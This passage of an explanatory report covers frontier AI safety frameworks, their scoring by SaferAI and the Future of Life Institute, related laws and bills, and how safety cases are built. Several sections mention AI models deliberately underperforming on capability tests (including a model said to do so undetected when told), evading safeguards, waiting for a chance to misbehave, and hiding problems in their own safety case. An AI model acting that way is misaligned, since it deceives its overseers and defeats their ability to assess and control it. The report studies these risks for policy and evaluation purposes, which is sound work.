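Neither company clearly justified its changes, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was correcting a mistake or loosening its commitments. Any one change might have a good explanation, such as a threshold that turned out to be in the wrong place or a named committee that no longer exists. But the timing can look bad. SaferAI notes that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the specific cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the next month, omitted those thresholds.

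SaferAI contrasts this with the long explanations Anthropic published when it dropped its promise to pause. Those explanations let critics respond to Anthropic's actual reasons, as several did, but they didn't make the new commitment any stronger.

### How much the scores can tell us

SaferAI graded companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct. A company with a short framework could score badly even if it was careful, and one that published detailed promises could score well even if it ignored them. xAI, for instance, promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card).

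The study also gives companies credit for having a process, even a bad one. For example, a clearly defined capability threshold earns credit even if the company has set it so high that a dangerous model would never reach it. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious, since it compares a young industry with practices that other industries developed over decades. So Anthropic's score of 34 percent doesn't mean that it is doing a third of what is needed to prevent a catastrophe.

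Several of the scores are also out of date. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Version 2.2 earned half marks for its commitment to halt development, a score that a new assessment would probably lower. OpenAI's 33 percent still applies to the latest known edition of its Preparedness Framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*, where safety frameworks are one of six subjects. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey of the companies. This was still the latest edition on the institute's website in early December 2026.

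| Developer | SaferAI, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two rankings are similar, which is some evidence that neither depends entirely on its method. But the index is harder to check, because the experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential.

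The panel's main complaint about frameworks was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said companies were now planning to release systems even when this was demonstrably unsafe. The index stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the Hugging Face break-in and the pauses that followed. Those pauses make his statement look too strong as a description of what companies do, though it is a fairer account of what some of their policies now allow.

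### Do the frameworks claim to know too much?

A more fundamental criticism comes from Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably lead to human extinction. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they give their own views, not those of the whole institute, and judge five frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. The companies have since replaced some of these frameworks and may have revised the others.

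They argue that a framework can fail at several points without anyone noticing. The company might not think of a dangerous capability, might think of it but fail to detect it in a test, or might detect it and then rely on safeguards that don't work. Under a sound framework, the company would estimate the chance of each failure and the risk that remains, then stop the work if the total risk exceeded the expected benefit. None of the five frameworks described a way to produce such estimates.

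Even if a company seems fairly reliable at each of the three points, its overall chance of failure can be much higher. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 10 percent chance of failing at each point and that the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is then about 27 percent. Readers could miss this if they saw only a list of safeguards without probabilities.

Collman and his co-authors also object to companies presenting their judgements as facts. They would add "we assess to" before "pose" where Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that pose severe risks, because a company can only protect against the dangers it has recognised. They also criticise several frameworks for treating a model's test scores as the upper limit of its abilities.

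Collman and his co-authors use persuasion as an example. Anthropic's March 2025 policy left out highly persuasive models because the company didn't yet understand the risk well enough. In the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that it wasn't overlooking any substantial threat. They reply that the company could have excluded persuasion by arguing that the risk was below some stated level, but not understanding a risk is no reason to think it is small. This is their best point, and it applies to any framework that leaves out a danger because nobody can measure it.

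An obvious problem with their proposal is that many of the numbers would be guesses. They accept this, but argue that a published guess at least gives other people something to criticise. They note that NASA often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. But NASA's estimates can draw on decades of launches and component tests, which gives them a much firmer basis than an AI company's would have. Publishing a wide range, such as "between 0.1 and 10 percent", would be more honest than giving a single figure, and would still show whether the company was accepting a risk that most people would reject.

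The essay also predicts that an honest estimate would show continued development to be reckless. It doesn't provide such an estimate, so this part of its case is much weaker than its criticism of the frameworks.

OpenAI has since moved slightly in the direction they wanted. Its 2026 governance framework estimates how likely some harms are, although it still doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive instead rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the odds through their safeguards and training. They can, but an estimate is still needed, just as engineers estimate the chance of a plane crash even though it depends partly on how well the airline maintains its planes.

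In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz describes Amodei as believing that competent work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

### What the law adds

Grades can embarrass a company but can't force it to act. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the Future of Life Institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. However, some laws now apply.

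| | California: SB 53 | European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must a developer produce? | A public framework, which also covers internal use, and a report with each new frontier model | A framework that meets the Code's criteria, sent to the EU's AI Office | A public framework, on similar lines to California's |
| What counts as a breach? | Failing to publish a framework, failing to follow it, or making materially false statements about it | Failing to meet the AI Act's duties; following the Code is one way to show compliance | Similar to California |
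| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Outside auditor? | Not required | Outside evaluators for some models, with exceptions | None confirmed |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

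The duties, penalties, audit rules and start date of a further measure, Illinois' SB 315, are unconfirmed.

California's law makes a company's own framework enforceable, but only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine is also small for the companies concerned. The law's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of that revenue. Under the EU's rules, a company with €20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to €600 million.

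A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises can encourage them to promise less. Both state laws reduce this problem by listing subjects that a framework must address, but a company can address them in very general terms. The EU's Code is stricter, since it sets criteria for the framework itself and calls for a written justification for why the risks are acceptable.

Companies can also limit their legal exposure by writing a separate document for regulators. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. SaferAI scored Anthropic's scaling policy because it was more comprehensive than the compliance document. If SB 53 applies only to the compliance document, a company could break a more ambitious promise in its main policy without breaching the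 law.

### A vague promise in practice

Suppose a large developer publishes a framework saying that if a model gives "meaningful" help with cyberattacks, the company will apply "appropriate" safeguards and "may" delay the release. Its next model can hack as well as a skilled professional. The safety team asks for six more weeks to build a monitoring system. The chief executive releases the model the next day, with no protection except its training to refuse harmful requests, and no attack follows.

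This plainly goes against the spirit of the framework, but California would have a hard time proving a violation. The company never promised to delay, and it can argue refusals were appropriate. The attorney general would have a better case if staff had also skipped a safety step the framework required and the company had announced that it completed every one. That announcement could be a materially false statement, although the law protects statements a company makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

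New York's law wouldn't apply to a release in 2026. From January 2027, it would probably have the same problem, because it also relies largely on what the company has written.

The EU's rules are the most likely to apply to this company, if it offers the model in Europe. The AI Office can examine whether the framework was good enough and whether the company did enough to reduce the risk, without having to prove that the company broke a promise. If the company hasn't signed the Code, it still has to show that it meets the AI Act's duties in some other way. The case would be hard, since the AI Office would have to argue what adequate protection means for a new kind of model, and the company could challenge its decision in court.

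The result in California would be different if the company had made a precise promise, such as to withhold the model until it refused 99 percent of harmful requests in a named test. Releasing the model at 90 percent would then be a clear violation. SB 53 therefore creates more legal risk for companies with specific frameworks than for those with vague ones, although a regulator would want the opposite.

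The US government can also stop a model without relying on a framework. In June 2026, within days of Claude Fable 5's public release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used an export-control directive and cited national security. This was faster and more forceful than anything in SB 53, but export controls weren't designed to judge AI safety, and a developer can't learn from them in advance how safe its model has to be.

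### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles

Anthropic has drafted a national AI safety law and shared an early, private version with members of Congress, according to the law firm Baker Botts' November 5 summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

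The federal government could stop a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Developers would have more protection than Anthropic had in June, when a directive from the department was enough.

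The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it replaced parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, developers would follow one set of rules instead of several, but the public would be better off only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the state ones.

On November 30, Amodei called for much more. Mathur reports that he wants companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and wants regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as release. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. The law would also prevent a company from training or deploying models beyond set capability thresholds unless its safety and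 security had improved to match.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. Companies that followed the new rules would still be liable under existing law for harm they caused. Allowing stricter state laws is hard to reconcile with the draft bill from earlier in the month, unless Anthropic has changed its position or plans to revise the draft.

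Amodei's principles are an outline rather than a bill, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for them outside Anthropic. President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and help China catch up. Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei opposes a ban or a full pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build such systems first.

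The value of his proposal depends heavily on the power to block training. Anthropic's delay of its next model was voluntary, and Amodei argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough, since one company that ignores them can put the public at risk.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) compares three other bills that would also let the government stop a dangerous model. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

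| Bill | Who tests the models? | Main power over developers | Status on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff |
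| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Revised version announced by Representative Lori Trahan |

Any of the three could reach the company in the worked case, because the government could act on the model's danger without proving that the company had broken a promise. The SAFE AI Act would do this most directly. Evaluators would test the model before the company used it internally, and the company would have to meet government standards. The company would also be liable for unintended actions its models took against other people.

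The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight of that work. Hashim and his co-authors think the center could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the power to order emergency halts would begin almost immediately. A company can release several generations of models in that time, so the emergency power might matter more at first than the standards.

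The White House is moving faster on audits. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and his co-authors report. An auditor that the company chooses and pays could still be useful, but the public would learn little from the findings if the company could decide what to publish. None of the twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study ruled out letting the company decide.

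### Shared standards without a new law

OpenAI published its proposal for shared capability limits a few hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI argues that common standards would let careful companies keep developing better models without falling behind less careful ones. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI didn't say who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

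Enforcement, the hardest part, is still undecided. If companies enforce the limits themselves, a company that exceeds one might face only criticism, as it does today when it weakens its framework. A planned industry standards body could write the rules and check compliance, but its membership, powers and start date are unconfirmed. To improve on the existing frameworks, it would need the right to publish its findings without a company's permission and a penalty large enough to matter to a leading developer.

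## What is a safety case, and how is one built?

Most frameworks leave the developer to judge whether a model is safe enough, and outsiders often see little more than the conclusion. In a safety case, the developer has to write out the reasoning so that others can check it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in the setting where people will use it. The developer writes the case, and someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers. Everyone starts by assuming the system is unsafe, so a weak argument counts against the developer.

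A safety case needs an argument as well as test results. A system card might report that a model solved 40 percent of a set of hacking problems. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why those were the right problems to use and why a model with that score is safe to release.

### From nuclear reactors to oil platforms

Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. In 1957, a reactor that produced plutonium caught fire at Windscale in England. The fire led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which draws on the practice of these older industries to critique AI safety cases.

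British nuclear operators still need an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) doesn't prescribe a format, but it expects a "trail from safety claims through arguments to evidence" (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022).

Offshore oil companies adopted safety cases after an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on July 6, 1988, killing 167 people. At the time, inspectors enforced one set of rigid rules on every installation, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation and that the regulator decide whether to accept it. The government agreed, and after November 30, 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters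 without an accepted case.

*Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), by the head of offshore safety at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how this changed what a company had to prove. Chemical plants on land only had to give the regulator certain information about their hazards, whereas an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. The operator could leave out a safety measure if the cost was clearly out of proportion to the risk, but it had to prove this.

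For example, an inspector enforcing a rule about fire pumps checks whether the platform has the right number of them. When reviewing a safety case, the inspector can ask whether the crew would survive if the fire reached the pumps first, and the operator can't answer by saying that it followed the rule.

The early results were encouraging. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found that managers generally supported the new system, though many complained about paperwork, and one company objected to writing separate cases for rigs with identical designs. It estimated that the industry would spend £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995. Nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the others gave most of the credit to Cullen's report, so it is hard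 to separate the effect of safety cases from that of the disaster and the inquiry.

Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit frontier AI because nobody can yet write a reliable list of sufficient precautions, and because developers know more about their models than regulators do. But a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and reviewers have to use their judgement, whereas a rule is usually public and easy to check. Regulators could set fixed rules for dangers they understand well and require safety cases for the rest.

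### The four parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. They illustrate these parts by sketching a case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account can use.

The scope describes the system, its safeguards, who can use it and how long the case remains valid. In the sketch, the developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompts and tools, and has to write a new case once the model improves more than that. The scope matters because the same model can be safe in one setting and dangerous in another. For instance, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights people have already downloaded.

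A safety case is much harder to write when its scope is broad. Engineers know roughly what an oil platform will do each day, but millions of people may use a chatbot for purposes its developer never considered. Developers may therefore have to write cases for particular uses rather than for general release.

The objectives define "safe enough". In the sketch, the chance that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in 10 million per year. An objective can also be a comparison, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends setting lower probability limits for worse outcomes, as aviation authorities do.

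A numerical objective is useful only if someone can tell whether a model meets it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the objective "no unacceptable cyber risk" because nobody could reliably turn test results into a probability of disaster. This objective is honest about that limit, but someone still has to decide what risk is unacceptable, and few developers have stated their risk tolerance precisely.

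In the arguments, the developer divides the objective into smaller claims that together would establish it. A reviewer has to check whether the claims are true and whether, if true, they are enough to establish the objective. For example, a model may have failed every hacking test, but this would prove very little if the tests were far harder than a real attack.

The evidence can include test results, expert opinions, forecasts, mathematical proofs and records of how the company works. Reviewers should repeat some of the tests themselves. In its newer guide, *Safety cases*, the nuclear regulator ONR also expects operators to identify weaknesses in their own cases and disclose where they used AI to write or analyse them. AI developers would need a similar rule, because a misaligned model that helped write its own safety case could hide problems.

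### How to draw an argument

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses the three elements in its name, where an "argument" is the reasoning that connects a claim to the claims or evidence beneath it. Here is a small example, simplified from the template by Goemans and colleagues:

- Claim: The model can't help an amateur find security flaws as well as a junior professional can.
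  - Argument: A test can stand in for the real work.
    - Claim: Amateurs using the model score lower on the test than junior professionals working without it.
      - Evidence: The results of a trial with both groups.
    - Side-claim: The test is a good guide to finding flaws in real systems.
      - Evidence: A review by outside security experts.
      - Possible problem: The developer may have chosen tasks that its model does badly.

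The argument in this example is a substitution, which replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a testable one. The side-claim states what must be true for the substitution to work. If the test is a poor guide to real hacking, the trial results don't support the top claim, however carefully the developer ran the trial.

The other common type of argument is a decomposition, which splits a claim into parts. A developer might argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it can't help with any of five kinds of attack. That argument needs a side-claim that the five kinds cover everything important.

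Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is similar to CAE but calls the claims "goals", the reasoning "strategies" and the evidence "solutions". It also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications, and two kinds of connecting line, so a GSN diagram can contain more information but takes longer to learn to read. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because it is simpler, while Clymer and colleagues use GSN. A missing step is easier to notice in either kind of diagram than in fifty pages of prose, although neither notation makes a bad argument better.

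### Ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer and colleagues explain the main kinds of argument with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is a baby who can't walk (inability), is in prison (control), or is an honest person who no longer steals (trustworthiness).

An inability argument is a claim that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if someone removed every restriction. Developers already run most of the tests needed to make this argument, and it can be very convincing if the model is far from dangerous. But it will stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues point out that an AI system able to do half the mental work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities.

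In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could do harm if unrestricted and argues that the safeguards would prevent it. The developer has to assume that some users, and perhaps the model itself, will try hard to get around the safeguards, and then show that they would fail. The argument also depends on keeping the weights secure.

A trustworthiness argument is a claim that the model won't cause a catastrophe even though it could. This is harder to test because a model might behave well in almost every situation and very badly in a few. Suppose a model does something catastrophic in one in 10 million conversations. A developer that tested 100,000 conversations would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing one, but a billion conversations after release would include about 100 of them. A model might also behave well only because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave.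 Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out for advanced models would probably take fundamental advances in research.

They also describe deference, in which people rely on a credible AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe. In the robber example, the head of a security company vouches that the diamond is safe. But people would first need good reasons to trust the adviser, so at least one system still needs a trustworthiness argument.

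Developers can combine these arguments. A model might be unable to help with biological weapons but very good at hacking, so its developer could use an inability argument for weapons and a control argument for cyberattacks.

### The 2024 cyber template

Goemans and colleagues published their template in November 2024, when developers still relied mainly on inability arguments. The work came from GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The template is for an imaginary model, so a developer would have to fill in its own tests and results.

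The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A complete safety case would also need branches for other dangers, such as weapons and loss of control, and an argument that the combined risk is acceptable.

Below this, the template separates conventional attacks from new kinds of attack that only AI might make possible. A developer can test a model on conventional attacks but cannot write tests for methods that nobody has thought of. For new kinds of attack, the developer instead provides evidence that it will monitor how people use the model, revise the case if a new danger appears, and take the model offline quickly in an emergency.

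Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the template connects a claim to evidence without an argument in between. The missing argument matters because good monitoring alone doesn't prove that a model poses no risk of new attacks. The developer would also have to act before an attack did serious damage, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could happen faster than anyone can respond.

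For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the attacker has technical skills but little knowledge of cybersecurity, as a data analyst might, and has up to $1,000 and several weeks. The attacker uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply.

The template ranks attackers in seven tiers, from a complete novice to a well-resourced state, and counts the model as dangerous if it raises an attacker to a higher tier. For the data analyst, that means becoming as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Developers should test at least the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

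This is reasonable for a weak model, but the tiers don't measure everything that matters. A model could let a skilled criminal attack ten times as many companies without making the criminal any more skilled. Goemans and colleagues accept that later versions should cover the number and scale of attacks, as well as attacks a model carries out by itself.

Since nobody should test a model on a real power station, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require similar skills. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. Separate sets of challenges test whether the model can find flaws and whether it can exploit them.

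The developer also has to decide which score would be dangerous. Ideally, it gives the same challenges to data analysts and apprentices who can use only internet search. If the apprentices solved 35 percent, for example, the claim would fail if data analysts using the model matched that score. But study volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals, so the result could make the model look safer than it is.

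Finally, the developer tests the model, both with human users and as an agent working alone or with some human guidance. An agent might do better than a person who asks a chatbot for help. The testers keep improving the prompts and tools, and keep training the model on successful solutions, until further work barely improves its performance. They also need evidence that the model isn't underperforming on purpose.

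In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of the time "very unlikely" to be capable of such deception. But developers can no longer assume this of leading models, because GPT-6 Astra could do it undetected when OpenAI's testers told it to.

### Why inability arguments expire

The template couldn't support the release of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. The claim that such a model can't significantly help an attacker would almost certainly be false, and better tests would only make this clearer.

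An inability argument can also fail before anyone proves that a model is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety, which a developer can measure by testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even the easy versions has a large margin. When the margin is small, a better prompt or tool could make the model dangerous, so the developer can no longer rule out the danger. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer rule out the danger that their models would help someone make biological weapons.

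Much of the work on an inability argument is still useful once that argument no longer holds. A developer can reuse the risk models and proxy tasks to test whether attackers can succeed with the safeguards switched on. The result is a control argument, which needs evidence about the safeguards as well as the model.

For example, Astra's refusal rate would matter to a control argument but not to an inability argument. OpenAI measured a refusal rate of 91.5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, but this shows why an argument based on refusals alone would be weak.

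Inability arguments can still work for less capable models and for harms that a leading model is far from being able to cause. Models with downloadable weights need a larger safety margin, because outsiders can keep improving them and the developer can't take them back.

### Defeaters and confidence

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, or why the evidence might not support it. Writers of safety cases list defeaters so that they can deal with them or admit that they remain. Goemans and colleagues include several in their template:

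| Possible defeater | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Commercial pressure leads testers to choose tasks the model does badly | Ask outsiders to check the choice of tasks |
| Governments keep some methods of attack secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| A state has better data for training the model to hack | Set a lower score as the danger level |
| The developer is reluctant to shut down a profitable model | Not worked out in the template |

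The last of these is the hardest for a developer to deal with alone. A company with an excellent emergency plan might still hesitate to use it if a shutdown would be very expensive. Someone outside the company might need the power to order the shutdown.

Each claim in the template is either true or false, but a reviewer will usually be only partly confident in it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future cases could give each claim a probability and combine the probabilities. Suppose the top claim depends on ten others, and a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 percent. If they aren't independent, the chance could be from 50 to 95 percent.

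The chance that the model is safe may be higher than 60 percent, because a model can be harmless even if part of the argument is wrong. But doubts about an argument limit how small a risk it can establish. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is wrong, and that if it is, the model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. That alone is a risk of one in 100,000 per year, which is 100 times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues. A developer that promises to keep the risk to one in 10 million therefore has to be extremely sure of its reasoning, and it is hard to see how any AI developer could be at present.

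### Keeping a case up to date

A safety case can become wrong without any change to the model, for example if someone discovers a new jailbreak. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers keep checking the numbers their case depends on. If a case assumes the model refuses 99 percent of harmful requests but it actually refuses 95 percent, five times as many get through as the case allowed for. Developers should also decide in advance which events require a new review.

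Clymer and colleagues want each safety case to cover a fixed period, after which the developer has to apply again. Independent auditors would monitor the model in the meantime, and approval would end immediately if new evidence undermined the case. Nuclear operators similarly have to review their safety cases periodically and manage changes to them formally.

Nuclear operators also start much earlier. ONR expects an adequate case before a project moves to its next stage, such as from design to construction. At the design stage, the case is mostly intentions and principles, and the operator adds detailed evidence as the work continues. An AI developer could likewise sketch its argument before training, so that it could see where it needed better safeguards or tests while the model was still easy to change.

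Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for focusing on whether to release a finished model. They contrast this with aviation, where aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout the design, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. The Hugging Face break-in supports their criticism because it happened during a test, so a safety case that covered only public release would have come too late to prevent it.

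## Where in a framework could a safety case fit?

Buhl and colleagues distinguish a framework, which is a policy for a whole organisation, from a safety case, which assesses one system. A developer would therefore normally have one framework and many safety cases. A framework alone tells the developer which dangers to test for, but the developer still has to work out whether a particular model is safe enough. If it had only safety cases, it would have no settled rules about when to write one or what to do if the argument failed.

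*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that developers need both a framework and safety cases. In a framework, a company can promise how it will respond to abilities that its models don't have yet. A safety case is about the current model, so even a perfect one would leave the company without a plan for the next model.

### How the parts match

Most parts of a framework have a counterpart in a safety case. The examples in this table mostly concern biological weapons.

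| Part of the framework | Counterpart in the safety case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | The objective, or top claim | The yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack with the model's help is below a set limit |
| List of threats | The branches of the argument | Weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage, plus a claim that the list is complete enough |
| Capability threshold | A claim to refute or accept | The model can significantly help a novice make a known weapon |
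| Capability test | Evidence about that claim | Results of an uplift trial |
| Required safeguard | A claim that the safeguard works | The classifier stops almost all requests for help with weapons |
| Safeguard test | Evidence for that claim | Results from outsiders paid to find jailbreaks |
| Rule for repeating tests | Conditions that end the case | A new tool makes the model much better at biology |
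| Rule for halting | None, so it stays in the framework | No release until reviewers accept the case |

The capability threshold changes the most, from a trigger for stronger safeguards into a claim that a particular model has reached the threshold. If the developer can refute this claim, it has an inability argument, and that branch of the safety case can be fairly short. Otherwise, the developer has to accept or assume the claim and argue that the safeguards keep the risk low enough.

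Developers already make safety arguments without writing them out in full. As Pistillo points out, a company that considers a model safe because it is below the thresholds is relying on an inability argument. Buhl and colleagues want the company to justify its claim that a model below the threshold is safe enough, a step companies usually leave out. Otherwise, a developer could test a model perfectly, find it just below the threshold and still release a dangerous model because the threshold was too high.

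Pistillo would also break each threshold into "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do the dangerous thing. In a safety case, a developer could then show that a model can't do the dangerous thing because it lacks one indispensable skill. These skills could also give earlier warning as a model acquires them. Pistillo wants standards bodies to agree on a list for the whole industry, but accepts that experts may disagree and that an international standard usually takes about three years. Companies could start sooner, through a group such as the Frontier Model Forum, with the skills that experts already agree on.

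The top claim of a safety case is the hardest part to take from existing frameworks, because few developers have stated their risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. Buhl and colleagues think early safety cases could use a substitute, such as staying below a capability threshold, and then move towards direct measures of risk as methods improve.

Other industries often set two limits on risk instead of one. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below the lower limit requires no further action. A company whose risk falls between the two can go ahead only if it has taken every reasonable precaution. This would suit AI developers, because a company with a single limit has little reason to make a model safer once it only just passes.

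### Showing that the developer kept its promises

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a developer could use a safety case to document that it followed its framework for a particular system. The developer would claim that it ran the required tests and applied the promised safeguards, and give evidence for each claim. This would make it easier for an employee, auditor or regulator to check whether the developer kept each promise, but it wouldn't change which models the developer may release.

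Anthropic already plans to commission a narrower check about once a year, in which outside reviewers assess whether it has kept the main procedural commitments in its policy. They don't assess whether the outcomes were good, so a company could pass such a review even if its safety arguments were wrong.

A full record would be especially useful under a law like California's, which lets the attorney general act against a company that breaks its own framework. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that regulators could begin by collecting safety cases without any power to block a model. Learning what the leading developers do would help regulators write rules for other developers. After an accident, a regulator could use the safety case to judge whether the developer was negligent.

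But this use of a safety case can't make up for a framework that promises only "appropriate" safeguards.

### Deciding whether the safeguards are enough

A safety case has a larger role if the company uses it as the standard for going ahead with a model that has crossed a threshold. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a framework could require an outcome, such as that safeguards prevent unacceptable risk, instead of listing the safeguards in advance. The company would have to hold the model back until its safety case gave reviewers good reason to think the company had achieved that outcome.

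Pistillo would have a company commit in its framework not to scale up or deploy a system further until a safety case showed that it was safe. The company would need a case at least before further development, before internal deployment and before release. If people later used the model in a setting the case didn't cover, the company would have to show that the argument still held.

Pistillo acknowledges a serious objection. Some researchers think frontier AI companies have less than a 20 percent chance of making safety cases that justify high confidence, and that the companies probably wouldn't pause if they couldn't. Pistillo proposes introducing the rule gradually. Companies would first write safety cases and use them to improve their frameworks, and later let the cases determine their decisions. This is realistic, but in the meantime a company could write a case, see it fail and release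 the model anyway.

A flexible standard can also be weaker than a fixed one, a complaint Mowshowitz made about Anthropic's 2026 policy. A framework could therefore require a short list of controls for every model at a given danger level and use safety cases to decide what else is necessary.

That list could grow. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators use safety cases to identify the best practices, then require those practices for later models with similar capabilities. A developer could do the same in its own framework.

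### Covering risks that no threshold names

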